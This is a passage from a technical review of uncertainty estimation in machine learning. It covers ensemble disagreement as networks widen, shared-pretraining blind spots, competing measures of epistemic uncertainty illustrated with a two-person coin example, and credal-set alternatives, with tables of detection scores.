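Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like an ensemble because its layers average over many units. Ensembles of wide networks would then be ensembles of ensembles, and their disagreement would shrink as the networks grew. The test used ensembles of 10 networks with two hidden layers, with handwritten digits as the familiar images and photographs of clothing as the unfamiliar ones. The last column gives the mutual information on unfamiliar images minus that on familiar ones.

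| Width, relative to the smallest network | Detection score, disagreement | Detection score, total entropy | Extra disagreement on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.824 | 0.833 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.169 |
| 8 | 0.842 | 0.847 | 0.144 |
| 32 | 0.847 | 0.851 | 0.099 |
| 128 | 0.848 | 0.851 | 0.100 |

The extra disagreement on unfamiliar images fell by almost half, while accuracy stayed about the same and the detection score rose slightly. On this dataset, the collapse changed the size of the estimates, but the wide networks still ranked unfamiliar images above familiar ones. Ranking inputs would therefore still work, but a fixed threshold set on a small network would let far more unfamiliar images through on a larger one. Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), who found the same effect independently, saw detection deteriorate significantly for networks of this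 kind trained on CIFAR-10. Total entropy was also a slightly better detector than disagreement at every width.

Disagreement between ensemble members falls as networks get wider, but the cause is less certain. Kirsch attributes the fall to averaging inside the network, and supports this with the claim that, at infinite width, all networks converge to the same function whatever their starting weights. This conflicts with Lee and colleagues' result that infinitely wide members still disagree because each keeps part of its random initial function. Members do coincide in the limit if they start from a function that is zero everywhere, as in the theory of Dern and colleagues. How far disagreement falls with width therefore depends on how large the random initial function is, which Kirsch's explanation leaves out.

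As further evidence, Kirsch extracted an ensemble from a single wide network by learning ten masks that each keep a different subset of the weights. The training objective rewards the masks for fitting the training data and for differing from one another. The ten subnetworks had almost as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But because the objective rewards diversity, this is weak evidence that the network was already working as an ensemble. The subnetworks' combined entropy was also worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's entropy.

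Kirsch tried a simpler way to extract an ensemble from large pretrained image models. These models usually average their features over the regions of an image just before the final classification. Skipping that step gives a separate prediction for each region, and Kirsch treated the regions as ensemble members. Disagreement between regions helped identify images that the residual networks classified badly, but it worsened calibration. The best number of regions varied with the model and the measure, and Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising.

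### Members that share a pretrained network

Many practitioners now fine-tune one large pretrained network several times, with different seeds or adapters. As with the adapter posteriors described earlier, the spread of the resulting predictions leaves out what another pretraining run might have learned.

The variance of a prediction splits here as it did for datasets and seeds:

total variance = variance between pretraining runs + average variance within a run

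Suppose that half of all possible pretraining runs would lead to a probability of 0.9 for some answer and the other half to 0.1, and that fine-tuning with different seeds varies the result with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The total variance is about 0.161, but an ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained network would have a variance of only about 0.0009, with its members all near 0.9 or all near 0.1. Adding members or resampling the fine-tuning data would not reveal the variance between pretraining runs.

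For the news articles and the skin lesions, Jain and Bates built their networks on pretrained ones, and their bootstrap varied the training labels and the seeds but not the pretraining. The bootstrap estimate therefore left out any disagreement between pretraining runs, so the share that the ensembles recovered could be considerably smaller than reported.

Among the models discussed so far, only the tabular foundation models had independent pretraining runs to compare, and a language model trained on a fixed collection of text could behave differently. A direct test would be to pretrain several networks, fine-tune each several times, and compare disagreement among networks from the same pretraining run with disagreement among networks from different runs, on questions the fine-tuning data don't cover.

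Even that design can miss an error if all the pretraining runs use the same text. If the text always mistranslates "kichwa" as "tail", networks pretrained with different seeds would agree on the wrong answer, with little epistemic uncertainty, and so would every model fine-tuned from them. Jiménez and colleagues would call this shared mistake a bias, and adding members to the ensemble would not make the models disagree about it.

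## Arguments about the measures and the representation

Researchers disagree about which number computed from an input's second-order distribution measures missing knowledge, even when that distribution is exactly right. They also disagree about whether a probability distribution can express missing knowledge at all. Benchmarks can't settle either question, so the arguments rest mainly on small cases that can be worked out by hand.

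### Two people and a coin

Let θ be a coin's probability of heads. Ann knows nothing about the coin and spreads her belief evenly over every θ from 0 to 1. Ben knows that it is a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, and he gives each a probability of 1/2.

Both forecast heads with probability 1/2, so both have a total uncertainty of 1 bit. Subtracting the average entropy of the coins each considers possible gives the mutual information. Ben's coins have no entropy, so his mutual information is 1 bit. Ann's average is

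∫ H(θ) dθ = 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.721 bits

which leaves her 0.279 bits.

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer and colleagues object that the measure of epistemic uncertainty ranks Ben and Ann the wrong way round. Ben has ruled out every coin but two, yet the measure gives him the highest possible epistemic uncertainty and gives Ann little more than a quarter as much. It also counts most of Ann's uncertainty as aleatoric, although she has no evidence that the coin is random. They also object to the measure of total uncertainty, because someone who spreads belief evenly between 0.45 and 0.85 has a total of 0.93 bits, less than Ben's, despite arguably knowing less than he does.

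### What a measure should satisfy

Wimmer and colleagues turn such intuitions into requirements. No measure may be negative, and:

1. Epistemic uncertainty is zero when all the mass of the second-order distribution Q lies on one predictive distribution.
2. Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when Q is uniform over the simplex, as Ann's is.
3. Spreading Q out around the same mean does not lower epistemic or total uncertainty. A strict version says that it must raise them.
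4. Moving Q towards the centre of the simplex without changing its shape does not lower aleatoric or total uncertainty.
5. Moving Q anywhere without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

Ann's case shows that mutual information fails the requirement about uniform distributions. It also fails the requirement about shifts, though less badly than the paper suggests. By direct integration, a uniform distribution on [0.3, 0.7] has a mutual information of 0.039 bits, and shifting it to [0.45, 0.85] raises this to 0.043 bits. The paper gives 0.08 for the shifted distribution.

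The paper's claim that mutual information also fails the requirement about spreading is wrong. In a paper on variance-based measures, Sale and colleagues, who include Wimmer, prove that mutual information never falls when Q spreads around a fixed mean. The KL divergence from a fixed mean is a convex function of the prediction, so replacing a prediction with two that average to it raises the average divergence. For example, with a mean of 0.5, a member at 0.7 contributes 0.119 bits, and splitting its weight equally between 0.6 and 0.8 raises this to 0.154. The original counterexample compared distributions with means of 0.7 and 0.5, so it did not test the requirement.

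A more serious problem is that the requirements on the list contradict each other. Suppose we replace each coin that Ann considers possible, with probability θ of heads, by a coin that is two-headed with probability θ and two-tailed otherwise. The mean stays at θ for every coin, so this only spreads out her belief, and the result is Ben's belief. The strict requirement about spreading therefore implies that Ben has more epistemic uncertainty than Ann, but the requirement about uniform distributions implies that nobody has more than Ann. With the weak version of the spreading requirement, both can hold only if Ann and Ben have equal epistemic uncertainty.

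Other researchers agree with Ben. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a machine that always lights the same signal, either red or green. They argue that before anyone has pressed its button, epistemic uncertainty about the output should be at its highest, because it should depend on how much the possible predictions differ, not on how many there are. Sale and colleagues revise the list in the same direction in their paper on distance-based measures. Among distributions with no aleatoric uncertainty, they assign the highest epistemic uncertainty to the one that divides its weight equally among predictions that are each certain of a different outcome. They still want total uncertainty to be highest for the uniform distribution.

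### Four alternatives

The alternatives replace mutual information with other summaries of Q. In the table, p and p′ are independent draws from Q, and p̄ is the mean of Q.

| Epistemic measure | Formula | Ann | Ben | Ann's score as a share of Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | E[KL(p ‖ p̄)] | 0.279 bits | 1 bit | 28% |
| Distance-based | ½ min over q of E[Σ abs(p(y) − q(y))] | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
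| Variance-based | Σ Var(p(y)) | 0.167 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Label-wise entropy | Σ E[KL of "y or not y" forecasts from their mean] | 0.557 bits | 2 bits | 28% |
| Pairwise divergence | E[KL(p ‖ p′)] | 0.721 bits | infinite | 0% |

All of them give Ben a higher score than Ann, so none resolves the original complaint. They differ in the size of the gap, and each has a drawback.

The distance-based measure of epistemic uncertainty is the smallest amount of work needed to move all the mass of Q onto one prediction. With two classes, it is the average distance of θ from its median. Total uncertainty is 1 − max p̄(y), the chance that the best single guess is wrong, and aleatoric uncertainty is 1 − E[max p(y)]. With these definitions, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty no longer sum to total uncertainty. If two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the total and the aleatoric uncertainty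 are both 0.25, while the epistemic uncertainty is 0.15. Both members would guess "cat", so learning which is right would not improve the guess, but the epistemic uncertainty is still positive because their probabilities differ.

Sale and colleagues prove that the distance-based measure meets all their requirements, though it meets the requirement about spreading only in its weak form. For example, four members at 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.1, and so do four at 0.4, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.65, which are more spread out around the same mean. With more than two classes, finding the best q requires a numerical search.

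The variance-based measure keeps an additive split and does not change when Q shifts, but unlike mutual information, it ignores the ratios between probabilities. A doctor may care about a ninefold difference in the risk of a rare disease, so whether a measure should stay the same when Q shifts depends on the consequences of errors.

Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, apply variance or entropy to each class separately and then add up the results. Suppose two members give probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) that a tumour is lung cancer, lymphoma or melanoma. The variance is 0.04 for each of the first two classes and zero for melanoma, so a hospital would know to collect more labelled scans of lung cancer and lymphoma. But the sum counts the same shift in probability from lung cancer to lymphoma twice. With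 two classes, the entropy version is double the mutual information, so it does not affect the dispute over Ann and Ben.

The choice between these additive measures made little difference in experiments by Sale and colleagues. They trained ensembles of five networks on images of clothing and tested how well each measure detected handwritten digits as unfamiliar data. The detection score was 0.895 for mutual information, 0.894 for label-wise entropy and 0.882 for variance. With ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and street numbers as the unfamiliar data, the scores were 0.760, 0.745 and 0.761, in the same order.

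Schweighofer and colleagues compare members with each other, because mutual information measures each member's divergence from the mean prediction, which may not match the prediction of any plausible network. Their measure equals mutual information plus a second term, the average divergence of the mean prediction from the members' predictions, which is 0.443 bits for Ann.

A drawback of the pairwise measure is that it has no upper limit, as Sale and colleagues point out. If one of two members gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.001, the pairwise divergence, averaged over all ordered pairs including each member with itself, is 1.24 bits. Changing 0.001 to one in a million doubles the divergence to 2.49 bits, while mutual information rises only from 0.306 to 0.311. Small errors in very low softmax probabilities can therefore dominate the estimate. With dropout on ImageNet, the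 pairwise measure detected unfamiliar images better than mutual information did, scoring 0.720 against 0.682. With an ensemble of ten different pretrained networks, the scores were 0.718 and 0.717.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can accept every number in Ann's and Ben's cases and deny that anything is wrong. Mutual information is the expected reduction in log loss on the next label from learning the true weights, or here the coin's true θ. Ben would go from a 50% forecast to certainty. Ann might learn that the coin is fair, which would not improve her forecast, or that θ is 0.9, which would reduce her expected loss by 0.531 bits. Her 0.279 bits are the average reduction over all the coins she considers possible. On this view, Ann's mutual information is lower because her ignorance about the coin harms her next forecast less than Ben's harms his.

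The same number is the expected information that one label provides about the weights. Ben learns everything about the coin from one toss, whereas Ann's forecast moves only from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3. Ann has more to learn in the long run, since ten tosses would give her an expected 1.23 bits of information about the coin and Ben can never receive more than 1 bit. The intuition that Ann is more ignorant therefore holds for a long series of labels but not for a single one. A measure for one label misses this difference, which a joint prediction for several labels includes.

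*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* adds a decision-theoretic argument against looking for one correct measure. A forecaster chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under their own beliefs, and that expected loss measures their uncertainty. The measure is entropy for log loss and variance for squared error. People with different losses should therefore use different measures, and requiring that shifts leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged amounts to preferring squared error over log loss.

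Schweighofer and colleagues' pairwise measure fits this scheme too. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) derives it from log loss when the forecaster predicts with a member drawn at random from Q instead of the mean. The measure's second term is the extra loss from forecasting this way. Averaging the ensemble's predictions avoids that loss, which is a reason to prefer mutual information for the usual use of ensembles.

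The Bayesian reply is limited because the expected gain is an expectation under the forecaster's own beliefs. If the coin is fair, endless tosses will leave Ann's total uncertainty at 1 bit and will not remove the 0.279 bits that looked reducible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* therefore recommends mutual information more as an approximate guide to how much the next labels will reveal about the weights than as a measure of the long-run reduction in uncertainty.

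The aleatoric part, too, is only an expectation under the forecaster's beliefs. Wimmer and colleagues argue that if total and epistemic uncertainty start at the same maximum before any data, an additive split makes aleatoric uncertainty zero, even for a fair coin. They conclude that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true randomness and should rise towards it as data accumulate. But Ann's 0.721 bits is the entropy she expects the coin to have, not a lower bound. It rises to 0.942 after five heads in ten tosses, and falls to 0.363 after ten heads in ten.

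They trained ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations on growing shares of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. In three of the four combinations, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell, which they count against the measure. A Bayesian would expect this fall when the labels turn out to be nearly deterministic, as they are for clear photographs. Their test with unfamiliar shapes is harder to explain. After training on rectangles, both methods gave higher uncertainty for random polygons, but the Laplace approximation's increase was nearly all epistemic, while the ensemble's increase was split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Both used the same formula, so the split depended on how each method had produced Q.

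A deeper objection is that Ann's uniform distribution does not express ignorance. If she knows nothing about θ, she also knows nothing about θ², the probability of two heads in a row. Yet her uniform distribution over θ gives θ² a 50% chance of being below 0.25, while a uniform distribution over θ² would give it a 25% chance. Choosing a uniform distribution therefore involves an assumption about which quantity to spread belief evenly over. Wimmer and colleagues make a related point. A uniform distribution does not distinguish someone who knows nothing from someone who knows that all values are equally probable, for example because a machine made the coins that way. A Bayesian may see no problem, since the two people should act alike on a single forecast, but the difference matters to someone deciding how far to trust that forecast.

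### Why labels cannot train a second-order distribution

If the prior is suspect, a natural idea is to learn Q from the data. Some methods train one network to output a second-order distribution directly, usually a Dirichlet, whose parameters set both its centre and its width. An ordinary classifier learns probabilities by minimising a loss on labels, so it seems that a network could learn its epistemic uncertainty the same way.

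Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show why training a network to output a distribution Q over predictions by minimising a loss fails to measure epistemic uncertainty. A popular loss scores predictions drawn from Q against the label and averages the scores. Suppose Q puts half its mass on a 0.9 probability of "cat" and half on 0.1. The average log loss is 1.20 in natural-log units, whichever label is correct. If Q puts all its mass on 0.5, the loss is only 0.69. For every convex loss, the loss of the average prediction is never higher than the average loss, so the network does best by putting all of Q's mass on one probability, which represents complete certainty about that probability.

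If a coin lands heads three times in four tosses, the distribution Q with the lowest loss puts all its probability on 0.75. The same is true after three million heads in four million tosses, so the amount of data has no effect on the reported epistemic uncertainty. Scoring only the mean of Q does not help, because every Q with the same mean then gets the same loss, however wide it is.

The data contain nothing to compare Q with. A learner can check predicted probabilities against labels, because labels are draws from the true probabilities. But Q describes the learner's belief about the true probability for a given photograph, which is a single fixed value, so nobody observes draws from Q. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning Q has to be Bayesian and needs a prior.

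The width of Q is restored by adding a penalty KL(Q ‖ Q₀) to the loss summed over the data, where Q₀ is a prior. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the total is the negative evidence lower bound, and the posterior minimizes it. But the modeller can also multiply the penalty by a constant, which then sets the uncertainty much as the temperature of a cold posterior does, even though the data are the same.

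Bayesian neural networks avoid the collapse because they derive Q from a posterior rather than choosing it by its score on the labels. The posterior and its width depend on both the prior and the likelihood. A broader prior or a more flexible network generally gives more epistemic uncertainty from the same examples.

Deep ensembles also avoid collapse, but less robustly. Training each member separately minimises the same average loss that makes a Dirichlet network collapse. An ensemble of coin models would collapse too, with every member predicting 0.75. Ensembles of neural networks avoid this only because different seeds lead to different weights, so the width of Q depends on the initialisation and the training procedure.

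### Sets instead of distributions

A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions with no weights on its members. Total ignorance about a coin's probability of heads, θ, is then represented by the whole interval from 0 to 1, without treating any value of θ as more probable than another.

Wang and colleagues build a credal set from the predictions of ordinary ensemble members. For each class, they take the lowest and highest probability that any member gives, and the set contains every probability vector within these limits. Suppose three members predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) for cat, dog and fox. The limits are 0.5 to 0.7 for cat, 0.1 to 0.4 for dog and 0.1 to 0.3 for fox. The set also contains (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), which is not a weighted average of the three predictions.

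They measure the epistemic uncertainty of the set in three ways. The entropy difference subtracts the lowest entropy in the set from the highest. Maximum mean imprecision is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of classes, here 0.3 for dog. The generalised Hartley measure asks how much probability the set leaves uncommitted between classes. In the example, the limits commit 0.7 of the probability to single classes, 0.2 to pairs and 0.1 only to all three together. Weighting each part by the logarithm of its number of classes gives

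0.2 × log₂ 2 + 0.1 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.36 bits

With two classes, this measure and maximum mean imprecision both equal the width of the interval. Ann and Ben both score 1, since the lowest and highest values of θ that each allows are 0 and 1. The set gives Ann the maximum score that Wimmer and colleagues wanted, but it treats Ben's two coins the same as her whole range.

Dropping the weights causes other problems. Members at 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same set as members at 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so one outlying member can determine the result. The set also tends to widen as members are added. If Q is uniform like Ann's, the interval spanned by five draws has an average width of 0.67, and for ten draws the average is 0.82. Learning is also harder, because a few tosses rule out almost no value of θ. The modeller has to choose a rule for when a value is too improbable to keep, just as they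 would have to choose a prior.

Comparisons between the two representations go back at least to *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). Later comparisons often used different networks for each representation, so differences in the networks' accuracy could explain the results. Wang and colleagues instead computed both representations from the same predictions. They trained six kinds of model, including dropout, mean-field variational inference and deep ensembles of five networks, ten times each per setting.

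In selective prediction, the model makes no prediction for the inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty. The score is the area under the curve that plots accuracy on the remaining inputs against the share declined. The table gives this score for CIFAR-10, along with three out-of-distribution detection scores. For two of these, the familiar data are CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar images show street numbers or clothing. For the third, the familiar data are a collection of ship photographs and the unfamiliar images show other ships.

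| Measure | Representation | Selective prediction | Street numbers | Clothing | Ships from other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Distribution | 0.9807 | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Variance-based | Distribution | 0.9815 | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.866 |
| Distance-based | Distribution | 0.9823 | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Entropy difference | Credal set | 0.9764 | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.852 |
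| Generalised Hartley | Credal set | 0.9822 | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.886 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | Credal set | 0.9819 | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.877 |

Neither credal sets nor distributions performed best throughout. The distance-based measure had the most statistically significant wins in selective prediction, and the generalised Hartley measure had the most in detection. The choice of measure mattered more than the choice of representation. On street numbers, the best credal measure beat the best distribution-based one by 0.013, while the distribution-based measures differed among themselves by 0.052. Comparing mutual information with the generalised Hartley measure would suggest that credal sets were much better, while comparing the distance-based measure with the entropy difference would suggest that distributions were.

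The entropy difference did badly in most tests, possibly because it can give a narrow range of predictions the same score as a wider one. With two classes, the intervals from 0 to 0.5 and from 0 to 1 both score 1, because each contains a certain prediction and a 50/50 one. The generalised Hartley measure is hard to compute for many classes because it sums over every subset of them. This is easy for ten classes, which have 1,024 subsets, but impossible for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

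Selective prediction is a weak test of these measures. On CIFAR-10, all but the entropy difference scored within 0.002 of each other, partly because the models were already accurate before declining any inputs. The test also uses only epistemic uncertainty, although the best rule for avoiding mistakes uses the total expected loss. Detection separates the measures better, but as a test of missing knowledge it has the weaknesses described earlier.

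Using identical predictions isolates the effect of the representation, but a credal set built from the members' predictions misses any error the members share, just as the variance of those predictions does.
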